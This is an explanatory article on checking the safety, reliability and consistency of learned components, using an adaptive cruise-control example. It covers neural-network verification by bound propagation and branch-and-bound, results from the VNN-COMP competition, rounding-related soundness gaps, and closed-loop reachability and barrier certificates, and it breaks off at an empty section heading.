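# Verifying the safety, reliability and consistency of machine-learned systems before use and during use

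## What dependability means and why learning makes it hard to check

Dependability is the engineering term for the qualities that justify relying on a system. Engineers developed its vocabulary while working on aircraft, power stations and computers whose behaviour followed from written rules. Many systems now also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a program that finds pedestrians in a camera image or one that determines how hard a car should brake. The vocabulary still fits these systems quite well, but the older methods of checking dependability fit them much less well.

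One example is a car with adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance function that holds a set speed and slows down behind other traffic. A small neural network, the controller, takes in a few numbers (the car's speed, the gap to whatever is ahead, and how fast that gap is closing) and outputs a command to accelerate or brake. A second, far larger network, the detector, turns each camera image into a list of the vehicles and people on the road with their distances, and the controller gets its gap from that list. The controller works in a closed loop because its command changes the car's speed, which changes the gap it receives as its next input. The car's makers intend it for main roads outside towns, in any weather except snow, at up to 100 kilometres an hour. Engineers call a system's intended operating conditions its operational design domain.

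### Safe, reliable, consistent, robust

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability in two ways, as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted" and as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The second definition is more practical because every real system sometimes fails, and somebody has to decide when it has failed too often or too badly. The paper lists five attributes of dependability. A system is available if it is ready to work when needed, and reliable if it keeps working correctly. It is safe if it does not cause catastrophic harm to its users or surroundings, has integrity if it is not improperly altered, and is maintainable if engineers can repair and change it. All five are matters of degree, and some conflict. For example, a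 cruise control that switches off whenever it detects an ambiguous shadow may be safer, but it is available less often.

Safety now usually means somewhat more than the absence of catastrophe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts injury and damage to health, property or the environment as harm, and defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It treats a system as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates. That level varies with the setting. For example, the same aircraft has one tolerable risk in airline service and another in military use.

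Reliability is how rarely a system fails to deliver its required service under stated conditions. For a system that answers separate requests, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on one randomly chosen request. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. An average benchmark score alone provides none of these.

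A car that never starts is unreliable but safe, because it harms nobody. Making a system more reliable can also make it more dangerous. *Safety*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning engineering, gives an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve can make even a thin-walled tank safe. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019) separates safety from reliability in its scoring by classing each run as a success, a task failure without harm, or a harmful failure. A run that causes harm counts as a harmful failure even if the network finished its task.

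A system is consistent if its outputs agree across repeated runs, equivalent inputs or successive moments. A detector that misses the same pedestrian in every frame is perfectly consistent but unsafe. AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can also fail consistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while an agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1.

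Robustness means keeping the right output when the input changes slightly, as when a raindrop blurs the picture of a pedestrian. The textbook chapter defines it as f(x) = f(x′) for all inputs x and x′ that are closer together than some small distance. This formula doesn't require the output to be right, so a detector that reports an empty road for every image would satisfy it. Any more useful detector violates it somewhere, because two nearly identical inputs can always fall on opposite sides of the line between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Engineers therefore claim robustness around particular inputs, and they have to choose a different distance for each kind of change, such as a tilted camera, fog or deliberate tampering.

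Writers disagree about which of these terms includes which. Avizienis and colleagues treat robustness as a secondary attribute. Rabanser and colleagues make consistency, robustness, predictability and safety four dimensions of reliability, but leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that AI researchers tend to use "safety" for everything they require of a system, while dependability engineers use it for one attribute among several. It seems clearest to treat safety and reliability as separate qualities within dependability. Consistency and robustness can support either quality without guaranteeing it.

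### From fault to failure

Avizienis and colleagues describe how systems go wrong as a chain of faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a flaw in a program or a broken wire, can lie dormant until some input activates it. It then produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. A failure occurs when the error causes the system to deliver incorrect service. Many errors never cause a failure, because something overwrites the wrong value or a backup makes up for it. The failure of a part is in turn a fault for the larger system that contains it.

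*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) points out that a neural network can misbehave even when the code that builds it has no bugs, because the training settings were badly chosen or the data was unrepresentative. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) fits such cases into the chain from fault to failure. Limits in the data or the network's design leave an insufficiency in the trained model, and certain inputs, which Burton calls triggering conditions, expose it.

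Suppose the detector's training images showed almost nobody with a large umbrella at dusk. The resulting weakness does no harm until such a person steps onto the road and the detector reports that the road is clear. This is a failure of the detector and an error in the car, whose picture of the road is now wrong. If a radar reports an obstacle, or the detector finds the person a frame later, the error is corrected. If the controller instead keeps the car at the same speed, the car fails and may hit the person.

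Engineers can act at each link. They can try to keep faults out, find and remove them, estimate how many remain, or build the system to tolerate them. To tolerate faults, they often add a monitor, which detects and reports problems during operation, or a guard, which checks a learned component's actions and overrides unsafe ones. Bloomfield and Rushby rely mainly on toleration because they consider it infeasible at present to show that a learned component is free of faults.

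### Checking the system and checking the specification

Verification checks that a system has certain stated properties. A specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, and validation checks the specification itself. Suppose the specification for the cruise control requires only that the car never come within two metres of the vehicle ahead, and engineers prove that it never will. If the car keeps that distance by braking so hard that drivers behind run into it, the verification was correct but the specification was bad. Avizienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, and they warn that people may recognise it only after it has caused harm.

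Checks also differ in when they happen. Design time is everything before the system enters service, including training and testing, and run time is the period when it operates. Avizienis and colleagues draw a separate distinction between static verification, which examines a system without running it, and dynamic verification, which runs it. Developers do both at design time, when they can examine many cases but have to guess which ones will occur in use. A run-time check examines the case that has actually occurred, usually in a fraction of a second and with no correct answer to compare against.

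For systems that can do serious harm, developers often collect the results in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the critical claims about the system are true. Since nobody can check everything, they must also decide the verification scope, meaning which properties of which parts to check, under which conditions, how strictly and when.

### What a trained network withholds

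Formal verification checks a system by mathematical proof. A program that does this needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). It outputs yes if the system satisfies the property in that environment. If not, it outputs no, typically with a counterexample. Learning makes all three inputs hard to supply.

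The best-known difficulty is specifying the property to be verified. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People can give partial rules for such a category, but they also need examples to convey it, which is a large part of why developers use learning. Even for a requirement as modest as "detect a pedestrian in the road", Burton notes that engineers would have to add which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance and with how much of the person hidden the system must still detect one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

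Salay and Czarnecki reject, for good reasons, the slogan "data is the new specification", which Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. A specification covers every possible input, perhaps infinitely many, while a training set covers only the examples in it. Those examples may not represent real driving conditions, and the dangerous cases are often rare. Training also doesn't verify the network, because it fits the network to the same examples that would have to serve as the standard.

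ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety under malfunction, recommends 83 software methods. Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of its verification and testing methods engineers could still use, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of each group remains usable. With a specification but a network nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods do. The figures depend on judgements about which methods still apply, but the gap is wide. Engineers can test such a network almost as before, but they lose most of the methods that rely on reading it.

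That loss matters because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, tests alone never justified the very highest confidence in ordinary critical software. Engineers supplied the rest through a near-complete understanding of how the system works, and they have no such understanding of a network with millions of numerical parameters. Automated proof does not easily fill the gap. Bensalem and colleagues note that classical verification is already difficult for programs of several thousand lines. The cruise controller is much easier to verify than the detector because it is small and has only a few inputs, each with a plain meaning.

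The environment is the remaining input. Engineers call a world closed when they can map and model everything the system will meet, and open when they cannot. Roads are an open world. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic, and a model loose enough to allow for everything would produce far too many false alarms. The National Academies describe another difficulty, with data from cameras, radar and laser scanners. Each input consists of so many numbers that it lies far from every other input, just as any two pictures differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel, so it is hard to say which new inputs the training data cover.

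Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car rather than the detector, which lacks a specification. "Keep a minimum distance from any object" is easy to write down and mentions no learned part. This helps, but the car relies on its sensors to measure that distance, and Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a guard for a self-driving car can hardly perceive other traffic without machine learning of its own. Showing that the car kept its distance therefore still depends partly on detecting pedestrians, the task nobody could specify.

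### Three forms of claim

Engineers can still make exact claims about learned components, and the form of a claim largely decides which evidence can support it.

A claim can cover every case. Burton writes such a claim as a contract stating that, for every input, if certain assumptions hold, the output meets certain guarantees. For the cruise controller, the guarantee might be that it commands braking whenever the gap falls below a set value. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, and passing tests cannot establish it unless they cover every possible input, so in practice it needs a proof. This kind of claim is usually too demanding for detectors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) considers the requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most one metre, and concludes that current perception systems cannot meet it "with probability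 1".

Burton therefore restates the contract so that the guarantee must hold with at least a certain probability among the inputs that satisfy the assumptions. Each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in actual use, a weighting that engineers call the operational profile. This weighting can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose a detector errs on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of images from rainy nights. If 99% of a driver's images are from daytime and 1% are from rainy nights, the detector fails on about 0.15% of them. If 20% are from rainy nights, the same detector fails on about 1.1%, about seven times as often. The evidence for meeting such a guarantee is a count of failures on a sample that resembles real use, and the rarer failures have to be, the larger the sample must be. Burton concedes that nobody can know the profile of real driving exactly, so any such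 figure is an approximation.

The remaining form of claim concerns agreement between cases. Computer scientists call such claims hyperproperties, and checking them takes more than one run of the system. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) traces the notion to Clarkson and Schneider's work on security, and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) includes robustness and fairness in this group. Testers can check for agreement without solving what Avizienis and colleagues call the oracle problem, that of deciding whether an output is correct. If the detector reports a person standing in the road in one frame and an empty road a thirtieth of a second later, at least one report is almost certainly wrong, and testers can tell this without labelling either image. But a detector that misses the same pedestrian every time also passes this check.

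Claims of different forms can also depend on each other. A proof that the controller brakes in time for every gap protects people only when the gap it receives is correct, and engineers can establish only how often that happens. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant learned components, makes this dependence explicit by giving each component a contract. What engineers establish about perception can then serve as evidence for the assumptions that downstream components rely on.

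## Proving properties of a trained network before use

A claim that covers every case needs a proof. To verify a network on its own, engineers write down a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that every input meeting the first condition gives an output meeting the second. For the cruise controller, the input condition might be that the car is travelling at 50 to 100 kilometres an hour and the gap is 5 to 20 metres, closing at 3 to 10 metres per second. The output condition would be a command to brake.

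The verifier searches for a counterexample, which here is an input that meets the first condition and breaks the second. Finding one disproves the property, and ruling out every possible one proves it. The verifier may also run out of time, which leaves the property undecided. Testing cannot rule out counterexamples even for the small controller, because a grid of a thousand values for each of its three inputs takes a billion runs and still leaves the values between the grid points unchecked.

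Such a proof covers one command for one set of readings. Showing that the car then keeps its distance requires a further proof about the car's motion in the closed loop.

### A small proof by hand

Most of the networks that verifiers handle use a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU to the result. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons, and the output

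y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The property to prove is that y never falls below −0.1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron receives a number between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a y between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range extends below −0.1, so the method fails to prove the property.

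The property is still true. The value −0.5 comes from combining the first neuron's output at x = 0 with the second neuron's output at x = 1, and no single x produces both. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it bounds each neuron's output separately, without accounting for their shared input.

Splitting the input range at 0.5 fixes this. For x between 0 and 0.5, the second neuron always outputs 0, so y lies between 0 and 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, the first neuron outputs between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 and 1. On both halves y is at least 0, which is more than the property requires, so these two short calculations prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

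A verifier can disprove a false property by finding one input that violates it. If the claim were that y never exceeds 0.4, the verifier could run the network at x = 0.6, get y = 0.5, and report that input as a counterexample.

### Bounding and splitting

Verifiers scale up both steps of this calculation. Bound propagation carries guaranteed limits through a network layer by layer. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues describe the aim as computing a lower bound on the network's output. If that lower bound satisfies the property, so does every actual output.

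Intervals get looser with every layer, so the better tools use straight lines as bounds, which keep track of the input the neurons share. In the toy network, the first neuron's output is exactly x. The second neuron's output never rises above the line x/2, which joins its values at x = 0 and x = 1. So y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative, and this proves the property without any split.

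An upper bound on y requires a line that stays below the second neuron's output. Any line α(x − 0.5) with a slope α between 0 and 1 does this, and gives an upper bound of 1 − α/2. A slope of 0 gives a bound of 1, while a slope of 1 gives 0.5, the true maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose team won the field's yearly competition from 2021 to 2025, tunes such slopes with much the same kind of optimisation that trains networks.

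When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately. It discards the parts it has proved and splits the others again, a method called branch-and-bound. It can split the range of an input, as in the toy case, or split on a neuron by treating the positive and negative values the neuron might receive as separate cases. Within each case, the neuron's ReLU is a straight line. Splitting inputs works well when there are only a few, while splitting neurons suits images with thousands of inputs. The *Clip-and-Verify* method reduces the work further by cutting away the areas of each part where the bounds already exclude a counterexample.

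*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve alone. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound. One that searched for counterexamples for a minute and reported "true" whenever it found none would be complete, but it would sometimes certify a dangerous network. Bound propagation without splitting is sound and fast but fails to prove many true properties. Adding branch-and-bound can make it complete for ReLU networks, but only without a time limit.

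Proving a property can take a very long time, because each split on a neuron can double the number of cases. With 300 neurons, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Good bounds eliminate most of them, but no known method keeps the work manageable for every network. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, as Szász and colleagues recall. NP-complete problems have solutions that are easy to check, and a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for all of them.

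*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that helps to show why. The benchmark turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to set each variable to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause holds. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) can represent the example clause. It outputs 1 when a and b are false and c is true, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 otherwise. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some assignment of 0s and 1s makes all the clause neurons output 0.

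The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which represent neither true nor false. To rule these out, each variable x gets a pair of neurons that compute ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5). The result rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Requiring it to be zero for every variable therefore leaves only true-or-false settings. A verifier that could quickly settle every ReLU network could then also quickly settle every such puzzle.

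This concerns the worst case. Three of the seven tools ranked in 2025 solved all 100 of the competition's 3-SAT networks, which had up to 100 variables.

### ACAS Xu and the yearly competition

The paper with the 2017 result also introduced Reluplex, a verifier that extended a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities to handle ReLUs. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, takes in five numbers describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. Useful properties are easy to write because the inputs have plain meanings. For example, one might require that the network never advise "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

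Kaulen and colleagues report that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition still uses the same networks and ten properties, which make 186 cases, and allows 116 seconds for each. In 2025 three tools solved every case, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware, but the cruise controller, which has fewer inputs than these networks, is now well within what these tools can check.

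The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. A case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a set of related cases forms a benchmark. The time limits in a benchmark normally total at most six hours. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost. In 2025, teams had to finalise their settings before the final cases became public.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. On each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100. On a 2026 benchmark of 1,080 cases about classifying sentences, the tool NeuralSAT answered 963 correctly and 86 wrongly, and ended with −3,270 points, which counted as a score of zero.

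Eight teams entered the competition in 2025 and one withdrew. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers thirteen tools and gives the results presented in July 2026. The table shows the seven tools in the 2025 main track and the runner-up in the 2026 main track.

| Tool | Score 2025 (of 1,600) | Cases solved 2025 (of 2,699) | Score 2026 (of 2,400) | Cases solved 2026 (of 3,373) |
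|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 95% | 2,344.0 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 92% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 90% | 1,725.5 | 78% |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 78% | 1,813.6 | 79% |
| CORA | 987.2 | 69% | 1,055.5 | 53% |
| NNV | 796.4 | 41% | 1,149.5 | 59% |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 59% | 489.3 | 41% |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 53% | 450.8 | 17% |

The two years are hard to compare directly because the 2026 main track included several benchmarks that had previously been in a side track. The winning method in both years was bound propagation on graphics processors combined with branch-and-bound. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is one of the competition's organisers, created the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck received no penalties in the main track.

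SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in 2026, suggests how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Finding a counterexample often takes little computation, and most of the computing effort goes into proving that a property holds.

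The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 cases range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 in both years. In 2026 the same tool solved only 123 of 200 cases on two vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, with about 70,000 parameters each. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on how much of the input may change and on the kind of arithmetic inside the network. The share of cases solved also depends on how researchers choose them. The α,β-CROWN team supplied several of the image benchmarks and removed from some of them cases that a basic method could already prove, so a share of 62% on such a set doesn't mean that 62% of ordinary cases are provable.

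Checking verifiers is harder than ranking them. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof usually comes with nothing that others can inspect. In the 2025 benchmark SoundnessBench, all 50 cases had hidden counterexamples, so every claimed proof was wrong. CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT 12, and the scoring gave them points for these. On the vision transformers in 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, far more than any other tool. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the cases where they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining cases may not expose unsound tools. As a remedy, both competition reports propose the long-term goal of requiring each verifier to output proofs that a separate program can check.

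### What a proof about images covers

ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of flight situations. A camera detector has no comparable property, because nobody can write down the condition "all images that show a pedestrian". Researchers usually prove robustness around sampled images. They take a picture from a test set, let every pixel value change by up to a small amount, and check whether the network's answer can change. A common limit is 1/255 of the brightness range, one step on the scale most image files use.

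Even this modest property often fails, including in networks with high test accuracy. One benchmark uses three networks that recognise traffic signs, with accuracies between 82% and 96% on German signs. Its 45 cases consist of three test images per network, each with five limits on how much a pixel may change. In 2026 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 cases, and no tool proved robustness in any of the 45.

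Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers that their benchmark's designer trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. With an allowance of 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable for 66.0%. For a network of the same design with an allowance of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A detector that misclassifies four images in ten is of little use in a car, even if it is robust on the rest. Making the first network wider raised its accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the proved share to 60.3%, partly because more proof attempts reached the 1,000-second limit.

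Such a proof for the car's detector is also limited to the neighbourhood of one test image. The next image from the camera will almost certainly lie outside the neighbourhoods of all the test images, because photographs differ so much pixel by pixel. The share of test images with a proof can give a statistical indication, but not a proof, of how the detector will do on similar new images.

A network can be robust even if its original answer is wrong, and for object detection the robustness property can leave out other requirements too. In a competition benchmark based on the detector YOLO, reduced to images of 52 by 52 pixels, a case counts as proved if at least one predicted box still identifies the same object after every permitted change. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 such cases in 2026. A detector can satisfy this property even if its other boxes are wrong or it reports objects that are not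 there. The property also doesn't cover the distance to the object, which a cruise control would need.

Some researchers replace the pixel changes with more physically realistic ones. The MetaRoom benchmark, for example, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. The movements are tiny, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, so this approach still needs much more work.

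A more ambitious attempt puts a second network, a generator, in front of the one under test. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that represent the surroundings, and produces a camera picture of a vehicle at that distance. The network under test then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, and can check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance over a range of distances and surroundings. In 2025 three tools settled all 21 cases, proving the property in 9 and finding counterexamples in 12.

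This is nearly the property the cruise control needs, and five inputs are far easier to handle than thousands of pixels. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which might not include a motorcycle at dusk or a lorry with a mirrored tank. The proof relies on the generator, which is itself a learned component, to specify what vehicles look like. Engineers would have to show by other means that the generator's pictures represent real roads well enough.

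### The network in the proof and the network in the car

Even a correct proof of the right property may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use. Verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so its results can depend on the order of the operations. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right in a common number format gives 0, because the added 1 is lost to rounding. Rearranged as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the same sum gives 1. A network adds up thousands of terms, and parallel processors may add them in a different order from one run to the next.

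Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for a network as defined mathematically and still fail to bound the outputs of the deployed network. They also built networks that behave well in theory but badly in particular computing environments, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for them. Jia and Rinard had earlier exploited a related weakness that arises when the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision.

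These demonstrations assume that somebody has tampered with the network and knows where it will run. A carmaker that trains its own controller is less exposed to this risk than one that buys a trained network from a supplier. But rounding can change a verdict even without an attacker. In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, so they published two sets of results, one with strict checking and one that accepted counterexamples within a millionth of the limit. α,β-CROWN's results hardly differed between the two, but NNV's score on one set of 200 images fell from 100 under strict checking to 0 under the looser rule. Strict checking had credited NNV with 190 proofs on that set and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. That makes 219 results for 200 images, so in at least 19 cases both tools got points for contradictory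 answers.

For 2026 the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples. They now require the input to meet its condition exactly, but give full points if the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001. Such a near miss no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the checking software also rounds, and a different program might judge a borderline case differently.

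In a 2026 side-track benchmark of 50 cases about one cruise-control network, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported 17 counterexamples. The 34 proofs and 17 counterexamples add up to 51, so at least one of the 50 cases has both an accepted proof and an accepted counterexample. No tool received a penalty, so the counterexample was presumably one of the near misses. If so, whether the property holds in a real car depends on how the car's processor rounds numbers.

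Some verifiers already account for rounding. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that most computers use, when it runs on an ordinary processor. The usual technique is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the verifier's rounding cannot make a bound too tight. Szász and colleagues accept that this gives correct bounds for the mathematical network. In their analysis of simple sums, it also gives correct bounds for the deployed computation if the analyst knows an order of operations that produces the lowest or highest result. They know of no verifier that remains sound when the order varies unpredictably.

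Another precaution is to leave a margin by proving a stronger result than the property requires. The toy proof showed that y is at least 0 when the property required only −0.1, and ordinary rounding error in a network that small is many orders of magnitude below 0.1. For a larger network, engineers would have to bound the accumulated rounding error before relying on such a margin, because someone who manipulates a network can make its deployed output differ from its theoretical output by as much as they like.

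The more direct solution is to control how the network runs. A small controller can run on one known processor with a fixed order of operations. It could also use fixed-point arithmetic, in which values have a set number of decimal or binary places. Szász and colleagues call this a promising alternative, because its rounding error has a known limit that a proof can include. Both options are much harder for the detector, which needs a fast parallel processor to keep up with the camera.

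## Proving that a machine steered by a network stays safe

Whether a proved property of the network's commands prevents harm depends on how the car responds to them. Suppose engineers have proved that the network commands full braking whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead is below 60 metres. On a wet road where full braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 77 metres to stop. If the network starts braking 60 metres from a stationary queue, it satisfies the proved property, but the car still hits the last vehicle at about 47 kilometres an hour.

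Safety also depends on what the network does after it starts braking. The braking property in the earlier example applies only while the gap is closing at 3 to 10 metres per second. Once braking has brought the closing speed below 3 metres per second, the network could release the brake or even accelerate without violating the property. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when somebody connects them to the requirements of the whole system. Engineers can make this connection by verifying the closed loop, which means analysing the network together with the equations of the car's motion. They can then try to prove a property of the car, for example that the gap never falls to zero.

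### Following every journey at once

The standard method is reachability analysis, which computes all the states a machine can reach from a set of starting states. A state is a list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as the gap and the speeds. A simulation follows the machine from only one starting state.

In an example small enough to work by hand, the vehicle ahead drives at a steady speed and a simple rule replaces the network. Once a second, the rule applies enough braking to cut the closing speed by 30%. For simplicity, we assume the closing speed changes only at the end of each second.

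1. Choose the starting set. Here the gap is 50 to 51 metres and the closing speed is 9 to 10 metres per second.
2. Bound the commands. The rule cuts the closing speed by between 2.7 and 3 metres per second. For a real network, bound propagation supplies these limits.
3. Bound the motion over one control period. The gap shrinks by 9 to 10 metres, so it ends between 40 and 42 metres. The closing speed ends between 9 − 3 = 6 and 10 − 2.7 = 7.3.
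4. Check that the new set contains no unsafe state, which here means a gap of zero or less. Then go back to step 2 with the new set, and continue until the end of the chosen period.

If no set along the way contains an unsafe state, no path from the starting set can reach one in that time. Real cars move continuously, so the tools must also compute sets that contain the motion between commands.

### Why the bounds grow

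The upper limit of 7.3 is too high because it combines the highest closing speed, 10, with the weakest braking, 2.7. At a closing speed of 10, the rule brakes by 3, so the true range after one second is 6.3 to 7. Interval arithmetic caused the same error in the toy network earlier, but in a closed loop the error feeds into the next step. Each second, the computed range of closing speeds becomes 1.3 times as wide, while the true range shrinks to 0.7 times its width. After ten seconds, the computed range is almost 14 metres per second wide, and the true range is about 0.03 wide. By then the computed set includes collisions, although the true gap never falls below 16 metres.

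The computed set is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. The machine is safe if the set contains no unsafe states. If the set does contain some, the analysis is inconclusive, because those states may be unreachable.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found an extreme case of accumulated rounding error with a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. They divided the possible distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells, and after each step they rounded the computed set of possible states outwards to whole cells. The car decides 20 times a second, so a slow car moves only a few centimetres per decision, but each cell covers 60 centimetres. Rounding could therefore move the computed set a whole cell closer to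 the obstacle at every step. As a result, they could not prove the car safe from any starting cell, even when it was far away and almost stationary.

Analysing several control periods together, and rounding only at the end, helped considerably. They proved 384 cells safe with two periods at a time and 2,669 with three. Simulations showed that 3,463 cells were unsafe, which left 3,868 undecided. The composed network became too large for them to go much further. They also tried a slower controller that decides only five times a second, which was easier to verify but slightly less safe. The undecided share fell from about 39% to 3.5%, because errors had fewer steps over which to build up, but there were 4.4% more unsafe cells.

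Two years later, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in 3,464. Much of the gain came from also working backwards: they computed which states could lead to a crash in the remaining time, then showed that the car could not be in any of them. This step completed 3,774 of the proofs. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time, nearly all of it on the cells the earlier method had left undecided.

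### A certificate for unlimited time

Reachability analysis covers only the period that somebody computes, unless the set stops changing. A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time without following the motion at all. It is a formula B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- B is negative at every starting state.
- B is zero or positive at every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the machine moves.

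A machine that starts with a negative B can then never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs.

In the hand-worked example, let d be the gap and v the closing speed, and take

B = (10/3)v − d.

The first term is the total distance by which the gap will still shrink if the rule keeps cutting the closing speed by 30% a second. B is therefore the distance the car needs minus the distance it has. At the start, B is at most 33.3 − 50 = −16.7. In a collision the gap is zero or less and the closing speed is not negative, so B is at least zero. After one second, d has become d − v and v has become 0.7v, which gives

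(10/3)(0.7v) − (d − v) = (10/3)v − d.

B has not changed, so all three conditions hold and the car never hits the vehicle ahead. The interval calculation could not prove this even for ten seconds.

The hard part is finding B. Researchers often choose a general form, such as a polynomial or a second neural network, fit it to the system, and use a verifier to check the three conditions. With a learned controller, the third condition must hold for the network's actual command at every relevant state, so the check still needs bounds on the network. Failing to find a certificate does not show that the machine is unsafe. A certificate also depends on the model of the surroundings. The one above assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, so it gives no guarantee if that vehicle brakes.

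### The cruise-control benchmark

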